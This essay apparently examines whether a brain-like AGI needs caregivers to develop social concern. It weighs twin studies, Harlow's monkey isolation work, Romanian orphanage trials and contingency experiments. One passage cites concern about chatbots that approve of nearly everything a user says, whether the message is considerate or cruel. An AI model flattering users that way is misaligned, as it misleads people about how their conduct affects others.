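Patterned light maintains the tuning that some of a kitten's neurons have at birth. Prenatal company affects timing in gerbils, since a female that develops next to a male in the womb reaches sexual maturity later. Suppose artificial learners raised without peers show no concern for others at the end of training. More training would help if peers only speed up the development of that concern, but not if peers induce it. If a component maintains a trait, a learner without it could pass every test at the end of training and still lose the trait a year later.

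### Why twin studies do not make caregivers dispensable

Twin and adoption studies seem to offer a quick way to judge whether a family is necessary. If growing up in the same family barely makes people more alike, perhaps families contribute little, and an artificial learner could do without one.

The usual method divides the differences between people into three parts. A is the share due to genes whose effects simply add up, C is the share due to the environment that siblings have in common, and E is everything else, including luck and measurement error. (These letters have nothing to do with the components in the earlier example.) Identical twins share all their genes and fraternal twins about half, so if the model's assumptions hold, the correlations within the two kinds of pair are

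> r(identical) = A + C
> r(fraternal) = A/2 + C

and therefore

> A = 2 × [r(identical) − r(fraternal)]
> C = 2 × r(fraternal) − r(identical)

Polderman, Benyamin and colleagues, in *Fifty Years of Twin Studies* (2015), combined virtually all the twin studies published between 1958 and 2012, which covered 17,804 traits in 2,748 publications. The average correlations were 0.64 for identical twins and 0.34 for fraternal twins, which gives estimates of 0.60 for genes (A) and 0.04 for the shared environment (C). The original researchers' estimates averaged 0.49 and 0.17. Polderman and colleagues attribute the gap to how researchers choose which model to fit. On either set of figures, the shared environment accounts for a fairly small part of the differences between people.

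But C measures differences between people, and a component that everyone has cannot create any. Byrnes makes the same point about genes in *Heritability* (2025). Genes are responsible for arms, but the heritability of arm number is low because almost everyone has two and most exceptions are probably due to accidents. Similarly, he notes, something that happens to virtually every child can have a huge effect while C stays near zero.

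A simple calculation shows how large the hidden effect can be. Suppose a fraction *p* of families supply some component, and growing up without it lowers a child's score by *d* standard deviations, measured among children who have it. The component then adds this much variance, where the other differences between children amount to 1:

> variance from the component = *p* × (1 − *p*) × *d*²

If 999 families in 1,000 supply the component and *d* is 3, the component accounts for only about 0.9 percent of the variance among children, even though losing it would move an average child down three standard deviations, to roughly the bottom one in 700. If only half of families supplied it, the same effect would account for about 69 percent of the variance.

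Nearly every family in the twin and adoption studies supplies the basics. About a third of the twin studies used American samples, while Africa contributed 0.2 percent and South America 0.5 percent. Adoption studies mostly compare families within one country and social class. Byrnes therefore applies the rule that parenting has little effect on how children turn out as adults only to reasonably common middle-class practices. The rule does not cover severe neglect or malnutrition, and children adopted from very poor countries into rich ones do end up with higher IQs as adults.

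The simplest twin models can also hide components that work only in combination with certain genes. If a family environment brings out a trait only in children with a particular disposition, identical twins who grow up together will tend to match on it, and the match will be counted under the genetic term, A. Byrnes cites an adoption study of educational attainment that found no such interaction, so the problem may be small for that outcome. It deserves more attention for social instincts, because the proposal depends on combining drives with experience.

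The effect of shared environment also depends on the outcome measured. Byrnes reports that shared environment strongly affects people's political party and religious affiliation, but not whether they are broadly liberal or conservative. Polderman and colleagues found an average shared-environment estimate of 0.27 for social values. Their results for conduct disorders, in which young people persistently break rules or harm others, were also consistent with a substantial shared-environment contribution. Social values and conduct are closer than most personality traits to what an AGI's designers would want an upbringing to influence.

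*The heritability fallacy* (Moore and Shenk, 2016) concludes that measures of heritability are almost worthless, because they don't reveal what causes a trait or how much the environment contributes to its development. Byrnes finds them useful for narrower purposes, such as guessing how an adopted child will turn out. His view seems better, since heritability studies do support the limited conclusion that differences among families that supply the basics have little lasting effect on adult personality. An artificial learner with human-like drives might therefore manage without exceptional parents. To find out whether it could manage without any parents, we have to look at studies of children who lacked the basics. In one such study, a Romanian trial, researchers moved children to foster care, and those moved before 18 months made the greatest cognitive gains, according to Tulane University.

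## What happens when almost all social contact is removed

Researchers may not raise a child in isolation to study the effects, but in the 1960s they could still do this to monkeys. The laboratory of Harry Harlow, a psychologist at the University of Wisconsin, took rhesus monkeys from their mothers within hours of birth and kept each one in a closed chamber where it could not see, hear or touch another monkey. Zhang (2017), in *Consequences of early adverse rearing experience (EARE) on development*, thinks today's ethical rules would most likely forbid these experiments.

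### Three, six and twelve months alone

After three months of isolation, some monkeys were so shocked by release that they stopped eating, and at least one died. The survivors were playing normally with others their age within about a month.

Six months of isolation did far more damage. Harlow and Suomi (1971) report in *Social Recovery by Isolation-Reared Monkeys* that the monkeys neither started play or grooming nor responded when others did, and that normal monkeys often attacked them without provocation. As adults, the isolated monkeys mated badly or not at all. Most of the isolated females that became mothers ignored or abused their first infants, and several killed them. Monkeys isolated for twelve months did not engage in even the simplest play, and Harlow's team stopped testing them with normal yearlings after ten weeks because the yearlings were mauling them.

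McKinney, Suomi and Harlow (1975) report in *Experimental Psychopathology in Nonhuman Primates* that the effects of isolation are worst when it is total, begins at birth and lasts at least six months. Isolation that is partial, starts later or is shorter has milder or less persistent effects. But the three-, six- and twelve-month groups all entered the isolation chambers at birth, so the monkeys that spent longest alone were also the oldest when they first met other monkeys. Comparing these groups cannot separate the effects of the isolation's length from those of its timing.

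The isolated monkeys matched normal monkeys on all but complex learning tasks, so a general failure to learn does not explain their behavior. Something missing from the chamber must be necessary for a rhesus monkey to develop ordinary social behavior.

It is harder to say which missing experience caused the damage, because the isolation chamber removed much more than company. In a chapter of *Environmental Influences* (1968), William Mason compares such studies to a sledgehammer blow and suggests that a few gentle taps might have taught us more. He divides the damage into four parts (strange repetitive movements, excessive fear, badly coordinated behavior such as mating, and failures of communication) and argues that they have different causes. He suspects that infants rock themselves because no mother carries them about. In his own small experiment, all three monkeys with a stationary dummy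 mother developed persistent rocking, while none of the three with a moving one did. He attributes much of the fear to a general lack of stimulation. A chimpanzee from an isolation chamber may need weeks of daily exposure before it will touch a block of wood, which has little to do with missing other chimpanzees.

Some monkeys grew up in milder isolation, in bare wire cages where they could see, hear and smell others but not touch them. Zhang reports the same kinds of abnormality in these animals, though usually less severe. Seeing and hearing others is therefore not enough for a rhesus monkey to develop normally. This finding, like the one from rats that could only look at the objects around them, is evidence against Byrnes's hope that an AGI could learn mostly by watching.

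Another possible explanation is that leaving the chamber overwhelmed the monkeys. Experimenters tested this by getting some isolates used to the test room during their isolation, but this made no substantial difference. McKinney and colleagues list three other explanations: the senses deteriorate from disuse, the brain circuits behind social responses fail to mature, or the animal misses early lessons on which later ones build. They had too little evidence to choose between them. Which explanation is right matters for an artificial agent, because its designers need not copy the deterioration or stalled growth of living tissue, but any agent that learns its social skills from experience could miss early lessons.

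### What isolated monkeys still recognize

Monkeys raised in isolation still showed some social responses. In *Monkeys reared in isolation with pictures as visual input* (1966), Gene Sackett kept monkeys alone from birth to nine months and showed them color slides of monkeys in various activities and of things unrelated to monkeys. Pictures of infants and of threatening monkeys produced the most play, exploration, calling and signs of distress. The threatening pictures became especially upsetting between about 80 and 120 days of age. During those weeks, when the monkeys could touch a lever to bring up a picture, they rarely chose a threatening one.

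No other monkey had ever threatened Sackett's monkeys, so he concluded that their fear was inborn and appeared at a set point in development. They may have been reacting only to staring eyes and an open mouth, without recognizing a threat. Byrnes expects the Steering Subsystem to contain crude responses of this kind, and learning does not easily explain why the fear appeared on a schedule.

Arthur Mirsky, in another chapter of *Environmental Influences*, describes a test that isolated monkeys failed. His three subjects had spent their first year in total isolation and the next three years with opportunities to meet other monkeys. He first taught each animal to press a lever when a signal appeared, to prevent an electric shock six seconds later. The isolates learned this easily. He then put two monkeys in separate rooms. One could see the signal but had no lever, while the other had the lever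 and could see only its partner's face on a television screen. To avoid the shock, the second monkey had to notice that the first looked alarmed.

Pairs of wild-born monkeys could use each other's facial expressions as a guide. Monkeys raised in isolation could not use other monkeys' expressions at all, and their own expressions were poor guides for a partner. Mirsky concluded that monkeys that don't acquire this ability in early infancy never will.

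Three isolates are too few to support that conclusion, and Sackett's infants faced an easier task. Still, Byrnes's account fits both results well. The genome can supply a reaction to a threatening face, but a monkey has to learn what a particular expression means and how to respond, which requires experience of faces and the events that accompany them. An artificial learner could likewise start with working detectors for social signals and still be unable to use them.

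### Recovery through younger companions

For some years Harlow believed that six months of isolation ruined a monkey for life. His laboratory had tried punishing isolated monkeys for failing to approach others, showing them slides, and gradually introducing them to the world outside, all with little success.

Contact with normal monkeys of the same age did not help the isolates much either. Isolates that met them daily for eight months remained inferior to them on almost every measure. From about the fifth month the isolates began to play a little, but only with each other. They also started to threaten other isolates, though never the normal monkeys that were attacking them.

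Harlow and Suomi then tried younger companions. They took four males that had been isolated for six months and introduced them to four normal females aged three months, at first for two hours a day, three days a week. The isolates huddled in a corner. The younger monkeys, which were still at the age of clinging, walked over and clung to them. Within a week the isolates were clinging back in their home cages, and within a month they were doing so in a larger playroom. As the young females learned more complicated games, they drew the isolates in. By the age of one year, the isolates explored, moved about and played almost as much as their companions. (The companions, for their part, had begun to clasp themselves slightly more often, possibly because they had learned it from the isolates.)

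All four isolates received companions, so the evidence that they would not have recovered anyway comes from earlier animals. That evidence is fairly strong, since those animals improved so little during eight months with normal monkeys of their own age.

The males also ended up playing like males. Young male rhesus monkeys wrestle and pretend to bite, whereas females mostly chase each other. The isolates met in pairs in the playroom and could wrestle with each other, but their normal companions were all female and played only female games, so the males cannot have learned to wrestle just by imitating those companions. Company seems to have brought out a style of play that the males were already disposed to develop, which is how Byrnes thinks an innate play drive should behave.

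Harlow and Suomi thought good company had to do two things. It had to make physical contact acceptable without frightening the isolate, and it had to provide increasingly complex social behavior to respond to. They based this on a comparison of several kinds of company:

| Company | Harmless contact? | Complex social behavior? | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal monkeys of the same age | no, they attacked | yes | limited, mostly with other isolates |
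| An isolated mother's own infant | yes | little | maternal behavior only |
| Heated cloth dummies, then other isolates | yes | little | clumsy play |
| Normal monkeys three months younger | yes | yes | nearly complete |

The mothers in the second row had abused or ignored their infants, but the infants kept struggling back to them for months. Some mothers eventually gave in and cared adequately for later babies, though their sexual behavior remained abnormal. So each kind of company restored roughly the behavior it let the monkey practice.

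The rows in the table come from separate studies of animals that differed in age, sex and length of treatment, so the table is weaker evidence than it appears for a minimal sufficient set of two components. It also concerns recovery, which may need different things from normal development. The young companions had themselves grown up without real mothers. They spent a month in a nursery, then had a simple dummy and two hours a day with each other. A living mother was apparently not necessary to meet the criteria that Harlow and Suomi used.

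Age may limit recovery. Melinda Novak and Harlow reported in 1975 that even monkeys isolated for a year could recover after watching other monkeys at their own pace and then meeting younger ones. *Development of Social Behavior in an Adult Total Isolate Rhesus Monkey* (Strongin, Gluck and Frank, 1977) describes a less successful attempt with an eleven-year-old female isolate, who lived with an infant for 20 weeks. Her social behavior rose from 0.7 percent of recorded behavior in the first four weeks to 16.6 percent in the last four. She slept beside the infant and groomed it, but she kept slapping and biting herself. When she later joined six other adult isolates, her social behavior fell to zero, and she was still avoiding company months later.

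This case involved one animal and no control, and the new group contained only disturbed monkeys. Still, it suggests a risk in trying to repair an artificial learner late in its training. The learner might acquire the missing social behavior but keep the habits it had developed in its place, and it might show the new behavior only toward the partner that taught it.

The details may not hold for other species. Strongin and colleagues note that rhesus and pigtail macaques behave differently after isolation, and the American Anti-Vivisection Society argues in a critique, the *Maternal Deprivation Report*, that little beyond the gross harm carries over even between these two. Human infants are born with looser instincts than monkeys, so Mason expected them to depend more on their surroundings in general and less on any one form of experience.

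### Putting a mother back one piece at a time

Experiments on rats show how to go from removing a mother entirely to testing which of her features matter. Dumas (2022), in *Adult Health and Early Life Adversity*, recounts experiments from Duke University in which Cynthia Kuhn, Saul Schanberg and Gary Evoniuk separated rat pups from their mother. The pups stopped growing even when the researchers fed them. The researchers then restored the mother's features separately. Letting pups only smell her or only hear her didn't help, and neither did an anesthetized mother whose milk they could drink. The pups grew when an awake mother returned and roughly licked and groomed them.

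Evoniuk then left out the mother and gave each pup ten firm strokes with a camera-lens brush every five minutes. The pups grew normally. The brush substituted for one part of what a mother does, and this substitute would have been hard to guess from a list of rat mothers' traits. But the outcome measured was growth, so the experiment does not show whether a brushed pup would become a normal companion or parent.

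### Random assignment in Bucharest

When Romania's communist government fell in 1989, well over 100,000 children were living in state institutions. Many had enough food to survive but hardly any individual attention. Unlike Harlow's isolated monkeys, they had other children around them and a changing staff who fed and washed them on a schedule. They mostly lacked an adult who knew and responded to them.

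Comparisons between children who stay in institutions and those who are adopted are unreliable, because families may choose the healthier children. To avoid this problem, Charles Nelson, Nathan Fox and Charles Zeanah began the Bucharest Early Intervention Project in 2000 with 136 children aged 6 to 31 months. They randomly assigned half to foster families that the project recruited and supported, and left the other half in their usual care. The researchers let children leave the institutions later, and many in the second group did. They still compared the groups as first assigned, which probably makes the benefits of foster care look smaller than they were.

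Anna Smyke and colleagues assessed the children's attachment at 42 months by watching how they behaved when a caregiver left and returned. About 49 percent of the foster children were securely attached, compared with 18 percent of those assigned to ordinary care and 65 percent of children who had always lived with their families. Children who moved to foster care before they were two were more likely to be securely attached than those who moved later.

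Social skill also depended on the age at which children entered foster care. Alisa Almas and colleagues found that by age eight, children placed before about 20 months were as socially skilled as children who had never been in an institution. Those placed later were less skilled.

Callousness, a lack of guilt and of concern for other people's feelings, is the outcome closest to what an AGI designer would worry about. Kathryn Humphreys and colleagues measured it when the children were about twelve. Children who had lived in institutions were more callous on average than those who had not. Foster care reduced callousness in boys but had no clear effect in girls. The benefit for boys seemed to come from how caregivers had responded to a child's distress, not from how warm they were in general.

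That last finding suggests that contingency matters, but it is weaker evidence than the rest. The project randomly assigned children to families but did not randomize how well those families responded to distress, and responsive foster parents may have differed from the others in many ways. The trial shows that living in a family causes better social development than living in an institution, but a family provides most of the six components at once.

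### The six-month threshold

The English and Romanian Adoptees study, which the psychiatrist Michael Rutter started in the early 1990s, followed 165 children whom British families had adopted from Romania before the age of three and a half. Most had spent nearly all their lives in institutions. The study compared them with 52 children adopted within Britain before six months of age.

In 2017, Edmund Sonuga-Barke and colleagues reported how the children were doing as young adults. Those who had spent less than six months in an institution had about as few problems as the British adoptees. Those who had spent longer had persistently higher rates of autism-like difficulties, inattention and overactivity, and disinhibited social behavior, such as wandering off with strangers. Many had low IQs as children but caught up by adulthood. The social difficulties lasted longer, even though the adoptive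 families were mostly stable and well educated.

Beyond six months, additional time in an institution made surprisingly little difference to the risk. This looks more like a threshold than a steady increase with time. Lasting harm seems to require a minimum amount of deprivation, which is the reverse of Whitehurst's "good-enough" model, in which a minimum amount of stimulation protects a child. But nearly all the children had entered institutions in their first weeks of life, so those who stayed longer also left at an older age, as with Harlow's monkeys. Six months might be the longest deprivation a child can tolerate, or the age at which children start to need something that institutions don't supply.

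The two studies also found different thresholds. The Bucharest children did well on some measures if they moved before 20 or 24 months, and only the youngest were anywhere near six months old when the trial began. The findings are compatible because the studies measured different outcomes, and a brain may need different experiences at different ages. But neither threshold is a general deadline for social development, and designers could not convert either one into a number of training steps.

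About a fifth of the adoptees who had spent more than six months in institutions had no significant problems at any age. They may have been less vulnerable for genetic reasons, or a staff member may have given them extra attention. If they received no more care than the rest, then individual attention in infancy is not necessary for every child. It would still be necessary for a high success rate, which the designers of a powerful machine would presumably want.

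### Three baby homes in St Petersburg

Moving a child to a family changes many things at once. A Russian and American team tried a narrower change in three St Petersburg orphanages for children up to about four years old, and published the results in 2008. Before the study, a child in these homes might meet 60 to 100 different caregivers in its first two years. The staff were competent and the food was adequate, but caregivers worked briskly and with little conversation.

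In one home, the team trained the staff to respond warmly to what children did during feeding, bathing and play. The team also reduced groups from about twelve children to six, gave each group a few regular caregivers, housed children of different ages together, and stopped moving children to new groups as they grew. A second home received only the training, and the third continued as before.

Children in the first home improved most. Among those without disabilities, the average score on a general test of development, where 100 is typical, rose from 57 to 92. They also grew better on the same diet, much as the brushed rats did, and showed more emotion and more organized attachment to their caregivers. Children in the second home gained less, and those in the third changed little.

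Training seems to work much better when the same few people are present often enough to use it. A caregiver cannot easily learn what a particular baby's cry means if she looks after twelve babies and may not see that one again for days.

The design has two large gaps. First, the team did not assign children to the three conditions at random, and each condition had only one home. If the first home had a better director or more cooperative staff, their effect would be mistaken for the intervention's. The team checked that the homes and children were similar at the start, but it could not check everything. Second, no home received the structural changes without the training. Smaller groups and familiar caregivers might have produced most of the improvement alone, or they might have had no effect without trained staff. A fourth home with only the structural changes could have helped distinguish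 these possibilities, but it would not have separated the effects of continuity of care, more attention per child and companions of mixed ages.

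## Contingently responsive agents

The caregivers in St Petersburg learned to respond to what each child did, and to do it warmly. Either change could have helped the children, so separating their effects requires a measure of responsiveness that excludes warmth.

### Measuring contingency

As a number, contingency (how far a partner's response depends on the learner's act) is

> contingency = P(response | the learner acts) − P(response | the learner does not act)

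where P is the probability that a response comes within some short window. Suppose a young learner calls out now and then. An observer records how often each of four partners moves toward it, both in the ten seconds after a call and in ten-second stretches without one:

| Partner | After a call | Without a call | Contingency |
|---|---|---|---|
| attentive caregiver | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| doting caregiver | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
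| dummy on a timer | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| wary playmate | 0.10 | 0.40 | −0.30 |

The doting caregiver is the warmest of the four, but she scores zero because the learner's calls don't change what she does. The dummy moves a great deal but also scores zero. The wary playmate backs off when the learner calls, so its score is negative, but the learner still learns that its calls have an effect.

The length of the window matters too. A caregiver who always comes after half a minute would score zero here, although she is reliable. Delays can disrupt learning in real children. In an experiment by Jessa Reed and colleagues, toddlers learned new action words from a parent, but not when a phone call interrupted the lesson. A response can also be well timed without being contingent, as when a television presenter asks a question, pauses, and says "That's right!" whether or not a child has answered.

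The measure's value depends on which act and which response are being compared. Compton and Nagendran (2026), in *AI Should Not Only Be Helpful. It Should Be Contingent*, worry about chatbots that approve of whatever a user says. Such a chatbot answers every message and never speaks otherwise, so the contingency of its replies on the user's messages is 1. But if it approves of, say, 95 percent of considerate messages and 90 percent of cruel ones, the contingency of its approval on how considerate the user is comes to only 0.05, so the user learns almost nothing from it about how to treat people.

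### Yoked controls

A partner who stops responding usually also provides less company, so any effect on the learner could come from either change. A yoked control separates the two. One learner's acts produce certain events, and a second learner receives the same events at the same moments, whatever it is doing. If the two learners turn out differently, the amount of stimulation cannot be the reason.

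For *Control and Early Socioemotional Development*, Mineka, Gunnar and Champoux (1986) raised 20 infant rhesus monkeys in five groups of four. Two "master" groups could operate devices that delivered food, water and treats. Two "yoked" groups had the same devices, but theirs did nothing. Whenever a master monkey earned something, the yoked monkeys got it too. The fifth group lived in a standard cage without the devices or the variety of treats.

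The monkeys entered these cages in their second month, and testing began in the second half of their first year. Master monkeys were less afraid of a mechanical toy robot and explored an unfamiliar playroom more than yoked monkeys did. On most measures, the yoked monkeys resembled those in the standard cage. Having control therefore seems to have helped the master monkeys, while receiving treats without controlling them did the yoked monkeys no particular harm.

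These outcomes concern confidence, and the results for social behavior are less clear. Masters and yoked monkeys reacted similarly to separation from their companions unless they could do something about it, in which case the masters coped better. In a second experiment, described in *Environmental Control, Social Context, and Individual Differences in Behavioral and Cortisol Responses*, Roma, Champoux and Suomi (2006) gave 12 infants treats for 12 weeks, either for pressing a lever or regardless of what they did. When alone in a strange place, the masters were more active and had a smaller rise in the stress hormone cortisol, but these differences disappeared when they had company.

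Confidence can also lead to behavior that an AGI designer would not want. *Rearing paradigm in a nonhuman primate affects response to beta-CCE challenge* (1988) describes giving monkeys from master and yoked groups a drug expected to make them anxious. Instead, it increased aggression, mainly in the monkeys that had grown up with control. There was only one group of each kind, so a single bad-tempered monkey could have affected the rest of its group, but the result is still a reason not to assume that a bold learner is well socialized.

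Human babies can learn a contingency without an agent. In *Did I just do that?*, 30 babies aged six and a half months played with an app that changed a visual display whenever they made a sound, while 30 yoked babies saw a display that changed regardless of their sounds. The first group learned the connection in five minutes. If a responsive partner provides only this kind of learning, a designer could replace the partner with a well-made toy.

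### Dummies, dogs and a responsive machine

Researchers gave young monkeys increasingly lifelike substitutes for a mother to find out what a partner adds. William Mason and Gershon Berkson compared cloth dummies that stood still with ones moved by a motor. The motor ran regardless of what the infant did, so the moving dummy was no more contingently responsive than the still one.

The dummy's movement seems to have made a lasting difference. Anderson, McKenney and Mason (1977), in *Effects of maternal mobility, partner, and endocrine state on social responsiveness*, tested four- to five-year-old monkeys that had spent their first year with either a moving or a stationary dummy. Females raised with moving dummies behaved more like wild-born females in nearly every respect. Males raised with moving dummies mostly held back when they first met a female, while males raised with stationary dummies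 approached often and were attacked and chased more. The males raised with moving dummies also adjusted their behavior better to whichever partner they had.

Adjusting to a partner is a social skill, and these monkeys developed more of it with a dummy that never adjusted to them. One possible reason is that a dummy that wanders off forces an infant to watch and follow it, so the infant has to respond to a partner that doesn't respond back. The definition of contingency covers only how the partner responds to the learner, but how the learner has to respond to the partner may matter as well.

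In *Formation and expression of filial attachment in rhesus monkeys*, Mason and Capitanio (1988) studied monkeys raised with either dogs, which respond to almost everything a young monkey does, or inanimate substitutes. At two months, some monkeys were strongly attached to their companion and some weakly. By four months all were attached, including those with inanimate substitutes, and signs of the attachment persisted until testing ended at 44 months. A rhesus monkey evidently doesn't need a responsive partner to form an attachment. Mason and Capitanio concluded that the type of companion mainly affects how responsive the monkey becomes.

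Other experiments showed the same pattern. In *Contrasts in visual responsiveness and emotional arousal* (1979), Wood, Mason and Kenney showed colored slides to monkeys between 18 and 30 months old. Those raised with dogs looked more often and for longer, and reacted more to novelty. Both groups had lived in outdoor cages with plenty to see, so dull surroundings don't explain the difference. In *Cognitive style* (Capitanio and Mason, 2000), the two groups did about equally well on most measures of problem solving, but the monkeys raised with dogs approached problems with consistent strategies. The same two groups had differed earlier in their ability to handle complex social interactions.

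Dogs are also warm, soft and mobile, and they pursue their own goals. A dog can't be yoked, because it would have to behave exactly like a normal dog while ignoring the monkey, but a machine can be yoked or disconnected.

For *Effects of a mechanical response-contingent surrogate on the development of behaviors*, Brunelli, Blake and Willits (2014) built a surrogate mother that responded to what infant monkeys did. It was an acrylic cylinder covered in artificial sheepskin, with two arms and a bottle of formula on top. Pushing a felt circle on its front produced a vibrating heartbeat, and biting or squeezing a pacifier played a friendly call recorded from rhesus mothers. Six infants grew up with this surrogate, and six with one that looked identical but had no heartbeat or call. The two groups did not differ significantly in any of the recorded behaviors.

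Both groups did differ from ten infants that had grown up in the same nursery without a surrogate:

| Behavior | With either surrogate | Without a surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| exploring the surroundings (surrogate excluded) | 29.0% | 21.9% |
| foraging | 11.4% | 3.4% |
| clinging to a companion | 5.6% | 11.1% |
| friendly behavior toward a companion | 10.6% | 18.5% |

The percentages are shares of the 15-second intervals in which the behavior occurred. The first three rows look like improvements, since nursery monkeys often cling to each other so much that they hardly explore. The last row may not be an improvement. The infants may have directed some of their friendliness at the surrogate or at other monkeys they could see, but nobody recorded this.

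The experiment is weak evidence that contingency doesn't matter, because it had only six monkeys in each group and the responsive machine sometimes failed to respond when wires came loose or batteries ran down. These failures made the machine less contingent. Its responses may also have been too faint for the monkeys to notice. Research on human babies has had similar problems. *Imitation recognition and its prosocial effects in 6-month old infants* criticizes an earlier study in which mothers said "Yes, good!" after a baby's action but didn't say it again each time the baby repeated the action. This would have made it hard for the baby to notice that its mother was responding.

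Even a flawless machine might have made no difference, because from about five weeks of age every infant lived with another infant, who was already a contingent partner. If either kind of partner is enough, as with B and C in the earlier example, removing one will have no effect even if contingency is necessary. A better test would need infants with no other responsive company, which would be hard to justify.

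### Face-to-face contact

Most of these experiments measured exploration, fear or problem solving. Dettmer, Kaburu and colleagues (2016), in *Neonatal face-to-face interactions promote later social behaviour in infant rhesus monkeys*, measured something closer to social motivation. They randomly assigned 48 nursery infants to one of three treatments for the first four weeks of life. One group received standard care, and a second received extra handling from people with covered faces. The third group received the extra handling too, but a person also gazed into their eyes and occasionally lip-smacked at them, which is a friendly gesture among rhesus monkeys.

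At two months, only infants from the face-to-face group looked longer at a video of monkeys than at one of geometric shapes. They also spent more time interacting with other infants, about 158 seconds per session compared with 125 for the handled infants and 117 for those with standard care. The face-to-face infants did not scratch themselves or cling more than the others, so anxiety probably didn't drive them to seek company. These differences had disappeared by five months.

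The comparison rules out touch as the explanation, but not simply seeing a friendly face. Testing contingency would require showing some infants recordings of the same gazes and lip-smacks at times unrelated to their own behavior.

Dettmer and colleagues also watched ten mothers and infants in a large outdoor enclosure. Infants that exchanged more gazes with their mothers in the first month started more social interactions at five months (the correlation was 0.78). But about half the mothers were never seen exchanging such gazes, and their infants developed normally. A monkey that lives among many others therefore probably doesn't need long mutual gazes with its mother, since any of the others might provide them.

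### Live and recorded partners

Experimenters cannot raise human babies in nurseries of this kind, so they alter a few minutes of social interaction instead. In 1985 Lynne Murray and Colwyn Trevarthen let mothers and babies about two months old see and hear each other over a live video link. They then played each baby a recording of its mother from earlier in the session. The recorded mother was as affectionate as before, but she was no longer responding to what the baby was doing, and the babies looked away and became unhappy. This isolates contingency better than the still-face procedure, in which the mother also stops showing any expression.

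Only a few babies took part, and when Philippe Rochat and colleagues repeated the test in 1998, two-month-olds reacted much the same to live and recorded partners. Jacqueline Nadel and colleagues did find a difference the next year, using a smoother switch to the recording. It is therefore still uncertain whether babies that young notice when a partner's behavior no longer depends on their own.

*Let's Chat* (2018) reviews evidence that from the middle of the first year babies respond more to a person who is present than to one on television. In several studies, babies who first saw a recorded person then reacted less to a live person on the same screen than babies who saw the live person first. They seem to have learned that people on screens don't answer. This drop in social motivation is a reason for caution about raising a learner on video, although a few minutes of lowered interest is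 far from a lasting deficit.

The better-known experiments are about language. In 2003 Michael Goldstein and colleagues found that eight-month-olds produced more mature babbling after ten minutes of their mothers responding to their sounds. Babies whose mothers gave the same number of responses, but timed to another baby's sounds, did not improve as much. *Intersubjectivity and the Emergence of Words* describes a follow-up that tested whether nine-month-olds would pick up particular speech patterns. Babies whose mothers answered their babbling with resonant vowels, which have a full, speech-like sound, produced more of those vowels. Babies whose mothers answered with words that alternated consonants and vowels produced more syllables of that kind. Babies who heard recordings of their mothers out of step with their own babbling did not adopt either pattern.

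Patricia Kuhl's experiments on foreign speech sounds are often cited for the same conclusion. Babies learned to tell apart the sounds of a new language when they heard it from a live person, but not when they heard it from television or audio recordings. *Mother–infant social and language interactions at 3 months* concludes that interaction with a live person is necessary at that age. But a live person differs from a recording in many ways besides contingency, such as being three-dimensional and able to follow the baby's gaze. *Social Interaction Affects Neural Outcomes of Sign Language Learning* mentions hearing children who failed to learn spoken English when their deaf parents tried to teach them through television, but there too, contingency was not the only thing missing.

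Roseberry, Hirsh-Pasek and Golinkoff (2013) separated contingency from physical presence in *Skype me! Socially Contingent Interactions Help Toddlers Learn Language*. They taught 36 toddlers aged 24 to 30 months invented verbs, such as "meeping" for a turning action. Some toddlers met the teacher in person, some talked to her over video chat, and some watched a recording of her video chat with another child. The toddlers then saw two clips side by side and were asked to find the one that showed meeping (*Young Children Learning from Touch Screens*). Toddlers learned the verbs in person and over video chat, but not from the recording.

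The recorded teacher paused after her questions, so she looked responsive. But she had warmed up with a different child and addressed that child by name. The toddlers who watched her were therefore not spoken to personally, and they also didn't get replies that fit their own responses.

*Let’s Chat* reports a larger experiment with a less encouraging result for video chat. It tested 176 toddlers on a harder task, in which they had to work out that a new word referred to an object hidden in a bucket. The speaker was either in the room or on a screen, and either responded to the child or followed a script:

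| | Responsive speaker | Scripted speaker |
|---|---|---|
| In the room | both ages learned | only 30-month-olds learned |
| On a screen | neither age learned | neither age learned |

The children learned nothing from the responsive speaker on the screen, so contingency was not sufficient. The older children didn't need it either, since they learned from someone in the room who ignored them, but the two-year-olds did. Earlier experiments suggest why video chat failed. Children of 24 months ordinarily follow directions from a person in the room about three times as often as directions from the same person on television. After five minutes of conversation and games with her over a live link, they followed the televised directions about as well as those given in person. *Let's Chat* gave the children no such introduction, and few of them had used video chat before. A learner may need to find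 out that a partner is responsive before it can learn from the partner's responses.

Contingency also seems to help outside the laboratory. *From behavioral synchrony to language and beyond* describes a program that taught parents of one-year-olds to notice what interested their child and talk about it. In poorer families, the children of trained parents then learned new words faster.

Together, the yoked experiments are strong evidence that responses which fit a child's own behavior help it learn to speak. They provide very little evidence about whether the child will care how the people who respond are feeling, since a toddler could learn "meeping" from a teacher and still be indifferent to her.

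### Byrnes's case for watching

Byrnes suspects that people learn most of their social behavior by watching others and that interaction is "the icing on the cake", though he doesn't think designers could leave interaction out entirely. He also sees watching as active, because a spectator can choose what to attend to, guess what somebody will do next, and act the scene out later. For example, a child who sees an older cousin calm a frightened dog can try the same thing on a toy that evening.

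Explicit teaching is rare in most societies, which also supports his view. According to Lancy, adults who do give instruction mostly want to manage how children behave at the time, not to pass on the skills they will need to earn a living. If children learn the important things without lessons, an AGI might be able to as well.

His remaining argument is about time. Silicon chips switch roughly ten million times as fast as neurons. Even if engineers were ten thousand times worse than the brain at running its algorithms in parallel, a brain-like AGI could live through 20 years of experience in about a week. Conversations with people would have to happen at human speed. If *L* is the total hours of experience, *H* the hours the AGI spends with people and *s* the speedup the rest of the time, then

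> training time = (*L* − *H*) / *s* + *H*

Twenty years is about 175,000 hours. With a speedup of 1,000 and no human company, training takes 175 hours. Including 5,000 hours of human company raises that to about 5,170 hours, or seven months. Company accounts for 97 percent of that time but less than 3 percent of the AGI's experience. By contrast, an AGI could watch videos at any speed. Designers would probably have to repeat the process many times to get it right. Byrnes expects that a team that insisted on human company would fall behind teams that had persuaded themselves it was unnecessary.

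Babies learn language poorly by watching. Babies and toddlers who watched recordings could choose where to look and could practice later, but they still learned less than those with a responsive partner. Children depend less on a responsive partner as they get older. The 30-month-olds learned from a scripted speaker in the room, and preschoolers learned new words from *Sesame Street*. Language models have learned to write fluently from an enormous amount of text that never responded to them, so an artificial learner doesn't need contingent partners to acquire language.

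The yoked experiments also differ from what Byrnes has in mind. A toddler who watches half of somebody else's video chat sees a woman react to a child who isn't visible. A film of family life would show both people, so a spectator could learn how one person's behavior affects another's. None of these experiments tests whether watching a complete exchange can replace taking part in one.

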